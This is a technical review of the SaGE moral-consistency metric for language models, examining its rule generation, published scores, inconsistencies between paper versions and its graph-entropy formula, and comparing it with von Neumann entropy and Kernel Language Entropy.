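Bonagiri and colleagues define moral consistency as following equivalent rules in situations that have the same meaning, so it is natural to compare the rules. Rules are also short and similar in form, so disclaimers, practical tips and differences in length should affect the similarities less. Several paragraphs recommending telling the friend might reduce to close variants of "You should tell your friends things that affect their lives."

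The prompt for generating rules is an instruction to write a general principle that contains a judgment, such as "you should", and an action, followed by worked examples from the Moral Integrity Corpus. In the published example, the question is "When is it worth it to fight a losing battle?", the answer is "It is never worth it", and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." This rule is an odd example to copy because it has no "you should", and a reader could take it as either defending cowardice or mocking it.

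The extra step of generating rules can lower the score of a consistent model. If two answers both recommend telling the friend, the generator might write a rule about honesty for one and a rule about loyalty for the other. The step can also hide a contradiction. "You should do what is best for your friend" fits both an answer that recommends telling and one that recommends silence, so a generator that tends to write such broad rules would make opposite advice look the same.

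Bonagiri and colleagues also used a different model, Vicuna, to write the rules. Each rule is therefore Vicuna's interpretation of an answer and may not be what the model under test relied on. Ziems and colleagues found that language models could write reasonable rules for exchanges they hadn't seen, but still struggled with some scenarios. Bonagiri and colleagues accept that the rule generator may itself be inconsistent, but expect the effect to be minor.

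An evaluator could measure this effect by having the generator write five rules for the same answer and computing their SaGE score. If the score is lower than it would be for five identical rules, the difference must come from the generator, since the answer did not change.

### Scores for models from 2022 and 2023

The table gives the published averages. BERTScore, the token-by-token comparison that Shrivastava and colleagues used for military advice, is included for comparison.

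| Model | SaGE on answers | SaGE on rules | BERTScore on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.243 | 0.252 | 0.355 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.263 | 0.268 | 0.369 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.277 | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.385 |
| OPT-13B | 0.312 | 0.318 | 0.412 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.407 | 0.499 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.648 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.362 | 0.452 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.575 | 0.660 |
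| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.568 |

These models are now of historical interest. Larger OPT models scored higher than smaller ones. Unlike the other models, the OPT models were not trained to follow instructions, so their low scores probably reflect rambling text at least as much as changing moral views.

Bonagiri and colleagues define moral consistency in terms of rules, but the score they emphasise as evidence that even the best models are morally inconsistent, 0.681, compares answers. It is the highest score in the table. Llama 2 13B has the highest score for rules, 0.575, while GPT-3.5 falls from first place to third and GPT-4 from second to fifth. Llama 2 13B also ranks first for answers when they are compared using BERTScore.

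The GPT models' BERTScores are also lower on rules (0.529 for GPT-3.5 and 0.486 for GPT-4), so SaGE's formula alone does not explain their drop. One possible explanation is that these models tend to cover the same few considerations in every answer, which makes the paragraphs look alike. A one-sentence rule has room for only one or two, and the generator may pick different ones each time. If so, the lower score reflects the generator's choices more than the advice.

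It's also unclear how high a perfectly consistent model would score. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), a short workshop version of the same work, provides a useful baseline. It reports scores for the paraphrased questions themselves, which are supposed to have the same meaning, of 0.860 with an earlier form of SaGE and 0.748 with BERTScore. Answers are longer than questions and can vary more in wording, so even a model that always gave the same advice might score lower than that. The work has no baseline for answers that give opposite advice, so we can't tell how close 0.681 is to the score of a perfectly consistent model or of one that contradicts itself.

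Bonagiri's thesis mistakenly interprets 0.681 as showing that even the most advanced models fail to reason consistently "more than 30% of the time". Getting such a percentage requires counting the cases in which a model contradicts itself, as *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* does with its ten pairs of paraphrases. SaGE averages similarities, so a model could score 0.681 by giving the same advice every time in different words. On the thesis's interpretation, the baseline of 0.860 would mean that paraphrases of the same question fail to match 14% of the time.

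### Temperature and accuracy

Bonagiri and colleagues also tested whether consistency depends on the sampling temperature, using 500 moral questions and temperatures from 0 to 1.5. When the model received the same question five times, its consistency score fell as the temperature rose, but when it received five paraphrases, the score hardly changed. They conclude that moral consistency is an intrinsic property of a model and that changing the sampling settings won't improve it.

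But the result has a less interesting explanation. At a temperature of zero, identical prompts should produce identical answers, so any added randomness makes the answers less similar. Paraphrased prompts already produce differently worded answers at zero, and more randomness may make little further difference. Neither curve measures how often the model's advice changed, because rewording also lowers the score.

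Another experiment compared SaGE with accuracy on two tests that have answer keys and aren't about morality. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. Bonagiri and colleagues found no significant correlation between SaGE and accuracy across nine models and concluded that consistency and accuracy are independent problems.

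The published scores don't support such a strong conclusion. They imply a correlation between SaGE and accuracy of 0.28 for TruthfulQA and 0.62 for HellaSwag. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.62 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.91, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

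### The check against human judgments

Three raters judged whether pairs of answers were equivalent (500 items, Krippendorff's alpha 0.868) to help validate SaGE. The researchers turned these judgments into a human consistency score for each question and correlated it with the automatic scores.

| Measure | Correlation on answers | Correlation on rules |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.391 | 0.412 |
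| ROUGE (shared words and sequences) | 0.459 | 0.476 |
| BERTScore | 0.522 | 0.527 |
| SaGE | 0.561 | 0.592 |

SaGE has the highest correlation in both columns, and BLEU and ROUGE have the lowest, as expected of measures that count shared words. These correlations are the only direct evidence that SaGE tracks human judgments of moral answers, and they are moderately encouraging. With a correlation of 0.592, SaGE accounts for about 35% of the variation in the human scores.

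Using rules increases the correlation only slightly, by 0.031 for SaGE and 0.005 for BERTScore. Bonagiri and colleagues call the increase significant but report no test. If each correlation is based on 500 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.592 runs from about 0.53 to 0.65, which includes the correlation of 0.561 for answers. Both scores use the same questions, and a test that took this into account would be more sensitive, so the advantage may be real.

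The human score is also hard to interpret. Bonagiri and colleagues coded each equivalent pair of answers as 1 and each non-equivalent pair as 0, converted these codes into a probability distribution and took its entropy. If the distribution consists of the shares of ones and zeros, complete agreement and complete disagreement would get the same score, because the entropy is zero whether all ten pairs from five answers are equivalent or none are.

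The researchers may instead have divided each code by the sum of the codes. The entropy would then be the logarithm of the number of equivalent pairs, falling from ln 10 when all ten pairs match to zero when only one does. This makes sense as a measure of consistency, except that it is undefined when no pairs match. The published description fits both calculations, but the correlations are much easier to trust if the researchers used this one.

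Bonagiri and colleagues also cite the annotations as evidence that the generated rules are reliable, but the raters compared answers, not rules. The slightly higher correlation suggests that the rules preserve some of what matters in the answers, but it doesn't show that any particular rule is a fair summary. Checking that would require reading a sample of answers alongside their rules.

### Giving the model a rule to follow

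In a final experiment, Bonagiri and colleagues added a human-written rule of thumb from the Moral Integrity Corpus to each prompt and asked GPT-3.5 to keep it in mind. The model's SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548, and its BERTScore from 0.529 to 0.565. They take this as a sign that models can learn to follow rules consistently.

Some increase was likely regardless of the model's moral views, because answers to a prompt that contains a rule will probably repeat parts of it, and the rules Vicuna infers from those answers will resemble it and one another. A useful control would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, as Li and colleagues did with their neutral sentence. An even better test would count how often the recommended action changed with and without the rule.

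The starting score of 0.438 is also suspicious. In the main results, GPT-3.5 scores 0.478 on rules, while GPT-4 scores 0.438. The other three starting scores (BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore) match GPT-3.5's rule scores in the main results to three decimal places. But the main GPT results cover a tenth of the corpus, whereas this experiment used 500 hand-picked items. Two different sets of questions are unlikely to produce the same averages on three measures, so the researchers may have copied the starting scores from the main results.

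If they did, part of the rise could come from a difference between the two sets of questions. If GPT-3.5's correct starting score is 0.478, the rise is 0.07 instead of 0.11.

### Figures that differ between versions

The workshop version and the full paper disagree on several other points.

| | Workshop version | Full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases per question | 10 | 5 |
| Items for human raters | 1,000, chosen at random | 500, chosen by hand |
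| Agreement between raters | Fleiss' kappa 0.68 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.868 |
| GPT-3.5, SaGE on answers | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4, SaGE on answers | 0.681 | 0.641 |
| GPT-3.5, SaGE on rules | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4, SaGE on rules | 0.533 | 0.438 |
| Falcon 7B, SaGE on answers | 0.559 | 0.584 |
| Llama 2 13B, SaGE on answers | 0.538 | 0.595 |
| Correlation with raters, answers | 0.561 | 0.561 |
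| Correlation with raters, rules | 0.696 | 0.592 |

The most consistent model is GPT-4 in the workshop version but GPT-3.5 in the full paper. This looks like a labeling mix-up in one of the versions rather than a new measurement, because seven of each GPT model's eight scores in the workshop version appear under the other GPT model in the full paper. The full paper doesn't explain the change. Its labels are probably the corrected ones, since it is the later version and the workshop paper now has a note referring readers to it. Still, this work isn't reliable evidence of which of the two models was more consistent.

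The ranking of Falcon 7B and Llama 2 13B also reversed between the two versions. In the workshop version, Bonagiri and colleagues found it surprising that the smaller Falcon was more consistent, and suggested that its training strategy might be responsible. In the full paper, Llama 2 13B is slightly more consistent, which removes the reason for that suggestion.

The two versions report the same correlations with human raters on answers, to three decimals, for all four measures, even though they describe different numbers of paraphrases, different samples of items and different formulas for the score. The correlations on rules all fell, and BLEU's fell furthest, from 0.619 to 0.412. If the researchers had repeated the whole human check, the correlations on answers should have changed too.

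Comparing rules instead of answers raises SaGE's correlation with the raters by 0.135 in the workshop version, but by only 0.031 in the full paper. The larger gain would easily justify an extra generation step. An evaluator deciding whether to generate rules should use the smaller figure and weigh it against the errors the generator can introduce.

### Little use on newer models

No later study seems to have applied SaGE to newer models. Bonagiri's 2025 thesis repeats the scores of the original eleven models. A project page by Precog, the research group in Hyderabad where he worked, lists only the 2024 paper. *Consistency in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, cites SaGE.

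Studies of newer models have mostly asked for short or fixed answers, which can be scored without rules of thumb or a graph. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* uses Scherrer and colleagues' entropy over actions and reports that Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most consistent of its four models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use entropy over five verdicts, which also helped predict which dilemmas would get a different verdict when rewritten, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49. These figures cannot be converted into SaGE scores, so it is unknown whether current models would exceed 0.681.

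Running SaGE on a current model would be easy because Bonagiri and colleagues have published their code. The evaluator supplies a list of questions and a function that returns the model's answer to each. By default, the code compares rules, but the well-known score of 0.681 is for answers. GPT-3.5 scored 0.478 on rules, so a new model that scored 0.60 with the default setting would be ahead of GPT-3.5, even though 0.60 is below 0.681.

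## What SaGE's graph entropy responds to, and other graph scores

SaGE uses vertex entropy, the entropy of the weights that a graph assigns to its points, where each point is one answer or one rule of thumb. Vertex entropy barely reflects agreement, and the published scores probably track human judgments only because the formula also includes an average similarity. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

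### The formula term by term

For $n$ texts, Bonagiri and colleagues build the score in four steps:

1. **Weight each text** by its summed similarity to all the texts, $f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$. The sum includes the text's similarity to itself, which is always 1.
2. **Turn the weights into shares** that add up to one, $p_i=f_i/\sum_j f_j$.
3. **Take the entropy of the shares**, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. This is the vertex entropy.
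4. **Scale and normalise.** Multiply $H$ by the average similarity $\lambda$, divide by $\ln n$, and subtract the result from one:

$$\text{SaGE}=1-\frac{\lambda H}{\ln n},\qquad \lambda=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(i,j).$$

They explain the factor $\lambda$ in a footnote. Vertex entropy captures the structure of the graph, and multiplying by the average similarity lets the score also reflect how alike the texts are. (As printed, $\lambda$ is too large by $1/(n-1)$, because the sum includes the self-similarities and the divisor doesn't allow for them.)

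The formula above has the minus sign that Shannon entropy requires, but the printed equation for the scaled entropy lacks it, which matters below.

### Why vertex entropy can't separate agreement from disagreement

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. In SaGE, this happens whenever every text has the same summed similarity to the others, whether or not the texts agree. If five answers are identical, each has a weight of 5 and a share of one fifth, so the vertex entropy is ln 5, the maximum. If the five answers are all equally unlike one another, their weights are smaller but still equal, so the vertex entropy is again ln 5. Ten answers split evenly between telling the friend and staying silent also reach the maximum, because each answer agrees with four others and disagrees with five.

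Vertex entropy falls when some answers are more central than others. Suppose three answers recommend telling and two recommend silence, with a similarity of 1 between answers on the same side and 0.3 between answers on opposite sides. Each "tell" answer has a weight of 3 + 0.6 = 3.6, and each "silence" answer has a weight of 2 + 0.9 = 2.9. The shares are 0.217 and 0.175, and the entropy divided by ln 5 is 0.997. The split therefore lowers the measure by only 0.003 from its value for perfect agreement.

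Distances do slightly better as weights. If the distance is 0.7 between answers on opposite sides and zero between answers on the same side, a "tell" answer has a weight of 1.4 and a "silence" answer 2.1, and the normalised vertex entropy is 0.987. Changing the 0.7 to any other nonzero distance scales every weight equally and leaves the shares unchanged, so a disagreement over timing and a flat contradiction give the same vertex entropy. If all the answers are identical, every distance is zero and the shares are undefined, so an implementation needs a special rule for that case.

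### The printed equations

The published equations omit the minus sign from the entropy, so they can't have produced the published scores. Without it, the scaled entropy is negative or zero, and subtracting it from 1 gives a score of at least 1 whenever the weights are positive. None of the full paper's average scores is above 0.681. Bonagiri's thesis reprints the equations with the sign still missing.

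Even with the sign restored, the formula gives more similar answers a lower score, because similarity raises $\lambda$, which increases the amount subtracted from one. The workshop version corrects the direction by using distance for both the weights and the scaling factor, but it doesn't divide by ln $n$. The table applies each version to five identical answers, the split of three against two, and five unrelated answers with a similarity of zero.

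| Version | Identical | Three against two | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper, as printed | 2.25 | 1.83 | 1.25 |
| Full paper, minus sign restored | −0.25 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Workshop version | 1 | 0.33 | −0.61 |
| Distance, divided by ln $n$ | 1 | 0.585 | 0 |

Only the last row gives identical answers a score of 1 and unrelated answers a score of 0, as a consistency score should. It is also most likely what the researchers computed. The full paper defines the graph's edges by cosine distance but then uses similarity for the weights, so a mistake in writing up the equations would explain the mismatch. The published scores also rise with BERTScore across models, which they wouldn't do under the second row.

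The code could settle the question, but the documentation that Bonagiri and colleagues published with it gives no formula. It lists a scoring function and a script for generating edges, "which might be used for calculating scores". The distance version is therefore inferred from the numbers and has not been confirmed in the code. Anyone who wants to use SaGE should first run the function on five copies of one sentence, which ought to score 1, and then on five unrelated sentences.

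Both versions also report the same two scores for the GPT models' answers, though their formulas differ. With ten answers and natural logarithms, the workshop formula gives 0.681 when the average similarity is about 0.86, while the version divided by ln $n$ gives 0.681 when the average similarity is about 0.68. Bonagiri and colleagues may have used base-10 logarithms in the workshop version. The logarithm of ten is then 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. This would explain the matching scores with the ten paraphrases described there, but not with the five in the full paper.

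### A score close to average similarity

If the distance version is right, the score has a simple reading. Let $\bar s$ be the average similarity over all pairs of different answers and $r$ the vertex entropy divided by ln $n$. Then

$$\text{score}=1-(1-\bar s)\,r=\bar s+(1-\bar s)(1-r).$$

In the example, four of the ten pairs have a similarity of 1 and six have 0.3, so $\bar s$ is 0.58. The second term, which contains all the graph theory, adds only 0.42 × 0.013, or about 0.005, so the score is 0.585.

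The graph entropy adds a little more to the score when one answer differs from the rest. If four answers recommend telling and one recommends silence, the average similarity is 0.72 and the score is 0.759. Five answers that all have a similarity of 0.72 to one another score exactly 0.72. SaGE therefore gives a somewhat higher score when the difference comes from a single dissenting answer than when the same amount is spread evenly. An evaluator might want this, though it is odd to need an entropy for it.

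The published results fit this reading. Across the eleven models, average SaGE scores correlate with average BERTScores, which are plain averages over pairs, at 0.99 for rules of thumb and 0.90 for answers. SaGE and BERTScore compare texts in different ways, so their scores for the rules would be unlikely to agree this closely if the vertex entropy added much.

Bonagiri and colleagues attribute SaGE's better match with human raters to the structural information in the graph. But they compared it with BERTScore, which differs from SaGE both in how it compares two texts and in how it combines the comparisons. Testing the graph's contribution would require comparing SaGE with the average cosine similarity from the same encoder. Until someone reports that comparison, the encoder is at least as good an explanation for SaGE's lead as the graph.

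Being close to an average isn't a fault in itself. If the similarity is 1 for answers with the same advice and 0 for all others, the average is the share of pairs that agree, which is a perfectly respectable measure of consistency. For three against two it is 0.4. An average can also predict errors well on factual questions. Xia and colleagues tested several measures with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and on TriviaQA a simple average of entailment probabilities was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, ahead of semantic entropy. (On SimpleQA, a much harder set, it did poorly.)

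The score's weakness is its reliance on the encoder's similarity values. If an encoder assigns opposite advice a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.3, the same three-to-two split scores 0.94.

### Von Neumann entropy

There is a better way to take the entropy of a set of similarities. Von Neumann entropy comes from quantum physics, where it measures how mixed the state of a system is. For a set of answers, it works like this:

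1. Write the similarities as a matrix with one row and one column per answer, and ones on the diagonal.
2. Divide every entry by the number of answers, so that the diagonal adds up to one.
3. Find the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Here there are as many eigenvalues as answers, and they add up to one.
4. Treat the eigenvalues $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ as probabilities and take their Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i\mu_i\ln\mu_i$, counting zero eigenvalues as zero.

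Roughly, each eigenvalue gives the share of the answers that lies along one independent direction of meaning. Five identical answers have only one direction, so the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the entropy is zero. Five unrelated answers have five directions, each with an eigenvalue of 0.2, so the entropy is ln 5. Vertex entropy is the same in both cases.

For three answers against two, with a similarity of $s$ across the sides, three of the eigenvalues are zero and the other two are

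$$\mu=\frac{5\pm\sqrt{1+24s^2}}{10}.$$

When $s$ is zero, these are 0.6 and 0.4, the shares of the two clusters, and the von Neumann entropy is 0.673 nats, which equals the discrete semantic entropy. When $s$ is 0.3, they are 0.678 and 0.322, and the entropy is 0.629 nats. The next table shows the same split as the two clusters become more similar.

| Similarity across the sides | SaGE, distance version | Von Neumann entropy (nats) |
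|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.408 | 0.673 |
| 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.629 |
| 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.546 |
| 0.9 | 0.941 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both scores move in the right direction, but they fail in the same way when an encoder gives opposite advice a similarity of 0.9, because a better entropy formula can't recover a distinction that is missing from the similarities.

When the similarity scores are good, graded similarity has an advantage over clusters. Suppose one model alternates evenly between "tell at once" and "tell after giving the partner a few days", and another between "tell at once" and "stay out of it". Strict clustering gives both models an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the first pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8 and the second 0.1, the von Neumann entropies are 0.33 and 0.69 nats. The evaluator doesn't have to decide whether a delay of a few days makes a different answer, but whoever supplied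 the 0.8 has in effect decided how different it is.

Von Neumann entropy is also concave, so when an evaluator pools the embeddings of answers to several wordings, the pooled entropy is never lower than the average entropy of the separate wordings, weighted by the number of answers to each. The difference can therefore still be used to measure the effect of wording, with the same caution about small samples.

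Von Neumann entropy requires a similarity matrix with no negative eigenvalues, because their logarithms are undefined. A matrix of cosine similarities always meets this condition, but a matrix of yes-or-no judgments may not. If a judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C, the eigenvalues before scaling are 2.41, 1 and −0.41. So judgments that fit no partition can leave von Neumann entropy undefined too.

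### Kernel Language Entropy

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, applied von Neumann entropy to language models' answers. Their objection to semantic entropy is that it treats answers as either equivalent or simply different, so "apple" is as far from "granny smith" as from "house". A kernel, in this setting, is a matrix of similarities without negative eigenvalues. Theirs doesn't come straight from embeddings. They build it from the labels of an NLI model, in six steps:

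1. **Sample the answers.** They used ten per question.
2. **Label each pair in both directions** as entailment, neutral or contradiction.
3. **Link the answers.** Entailment counts 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0, and the weight of a link is the sum over the two directions. Equivalent answers therefore have a link of 2, answers that merely differ a link of 1, and contradictory answers no link.
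4. **Form the graph Laplacian**, $L=D-W$, where $W$ contains the weights of the links and $D$ has each answer's total weight on its diagonal.
5. **Compute the heat kernel**, $K=e^{-tL}$, and rescale it so that every diagonal entry is one divided by the number of answers.
6. **Take the von Neumann entropy** of the result.

The heat kernel is easiest to picture as literal heat. Put one unit of heat on one answer and let it flow along the links for a time $t$. The kernel records how much reaches each of the other answers. Two answers count as similar if heat passes easily between them, whether directly or through others. This detour also removes the problem of negative eigenvalues, since $e^{-tL}$ never has any, even when the labels fit no partition. The order of the answers makes no difference either. (A variant called KLE-c first groups the answers with the usual entailment algorithm and then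 measures the similarity between clusters, so it can still depend on the order.)

Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy for any partition. They give each cluster its own block in the kernel matrix, fill the block with the cluster's probability divided by its number of answers, and put zeros everywhere else. Each block's only nonzero eigenvalue is the cluster's probability. For five answers split three to two, the nonzero eigenvalues are again 0.6 and 0.4.

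The heat kernel's effect on moral answers depends heavily on $t$. The table shows the six steps applied to ten answers, five of each kind, assuming all labels are correct.

| Five answers | Five answers | Semantic entropy | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.3$ | $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell your friend | You should tell your friend | 0 | 1.89 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Tell your friend | Tell your friend, who has a right to know | 0.69 | 2.02 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
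| Tell your friend, who has a right to know | Tell your friend, who could catch an infection | 0.69 | 2.11 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Tell your friend | Don't tell your friend | 0.69 | 2.19 | 1.37 | 0.70 |

At $t=0.3$ the ranking is roughly right: an added reason raises the entropy a little, a different reason raises it more, and a reversal raises it most. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish the last three rows, while Logical Graph Uncertainty separates them in a different way. At $t=0.1$ the heat has hardly spread, so even equivalent answers look almost unrelated. At $t=1$ it has spread along every link, and only an outright contradiction leaves any entropy.

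So the method replaces the grouping threshold with another setting that has much the same effect. A long diffusion also has the weakness of single linkage. A single "it depends" answer that is neutral towards both sides can let heat pass from "tell" to "don't tell", and with enough time the entropy falls to zero.

Under the published formulas, the effect of $t$ also depends on the number of answers, because more answers mean more links for heat to flow through. At $t=0.3$, an even split between two different reasons gives 0.61 nats with ten answers and 1.08 nats with four. An evaluator has to fix both $t$ and the number of answers before comparing models.

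Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ without labelled answers. They start with a graph that has no links, add links one at a time, and plot how the entropy changes. They reject values of $t$ for which the entropy drops to zero after only a few links. On factual questions, settings chosen from these plots did about as well as settings tuned on 100 labelled questions per dataset. The method is therefore useful for contested moral questions, where nobody has labels for correct answers. However, it only rules out bad values, and both 0.3 and a somewhat larger $t$ might pass while giving quite different consistency scores.

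The greater difficulty with moral advice is that an NLI model may label nearly every pair of long answers neutral, as in Shrivastava and colleagues' crisis simulations. If the model labels all 45 pairs of ten answers neutral, every link has a weight of 1, and at $t=0.3$ the score is 1.30 nats whatever the answers recommend. As with clustering, each answer would first need to be reduced to its recommendation.

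### How the graph scores performed on factual questions

None of the published tests of Kernel Language Entropy described here used moral answers. Nikitin and colleagues ran 60 tests, one for each pairing of twelve versions of the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with five question sets, which covered trivia, reading comprehension, web searches, biomedicine and arithmetic. The scores again measure how well high entropy predicted a wrong answer.

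The paper gives exact figures for the two largest models, Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct. Averaged over the ten combinations, the heat kernel scored 0.79, asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.75, and semantic entropy scored 0.72. The heat kernel scored lower than semantic entropy in one of the ten, Falcon on web searches (0.76 against 0.78). These models are now several generations old, but the comparison is still informative because every method scored the same answers.

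Other versions of the kernel also beat semantic entropy overall, including one with a second setting for smoothness and one that used the NLI model's probabilities instead of its labels. The plain heat kernel did best, and it needs no token probabilities.

A later comparison by Hoche and colleagues confirms the advantage. When an NLI model compared the answers, Kernel Language Entropy with the heat kernel averaged 0.677 and semantic entropy averaged 0.610. With the encoder they trained, the averages were 0.756 and 0.726. Replacing the NLI model with the encoder therefore improved the results more than changing the entropy did, and it reduced the gap between the two methods by more than half.

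Their test also included the entropy of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix itself, which uses no graph or diffusion. With the trained encoder, it scored 0.759, level with the heat kernel. An evaluator whose similarities already respond to the recommended action can probably skip the Laplacian and avoid having to choose $t$.

Xia and colleagues describe a method by Lin and colleagues that also treats answers as points in a graph. It derives several measures from the total weight of each point's links, which is essentially SaGE's weight, and from the graph's Laplacian. The Laplacian is more informative because its number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no link between them. In the example of three against two, there are two zero eigenvalues if the similarity across the sides is zero. If that similarity is 0.3, one of them becomes 1.5, which shows that the groups are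 connected. Xia and colleagues tested neither this method nor Kernel Language Entropy.

*Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) applies von Neumann entropy to single tokens rather than whole answers. It estimates the entropy of the model's distribution over candidate tokens and accounts for how their meanings are related, so two candidates with the same meaning should add little uncertainty. For moral advice, this might be useful at the point where a model answers "Yes" or "No", but much less so when the recommendation comes only in the last sentence of a paragraph.
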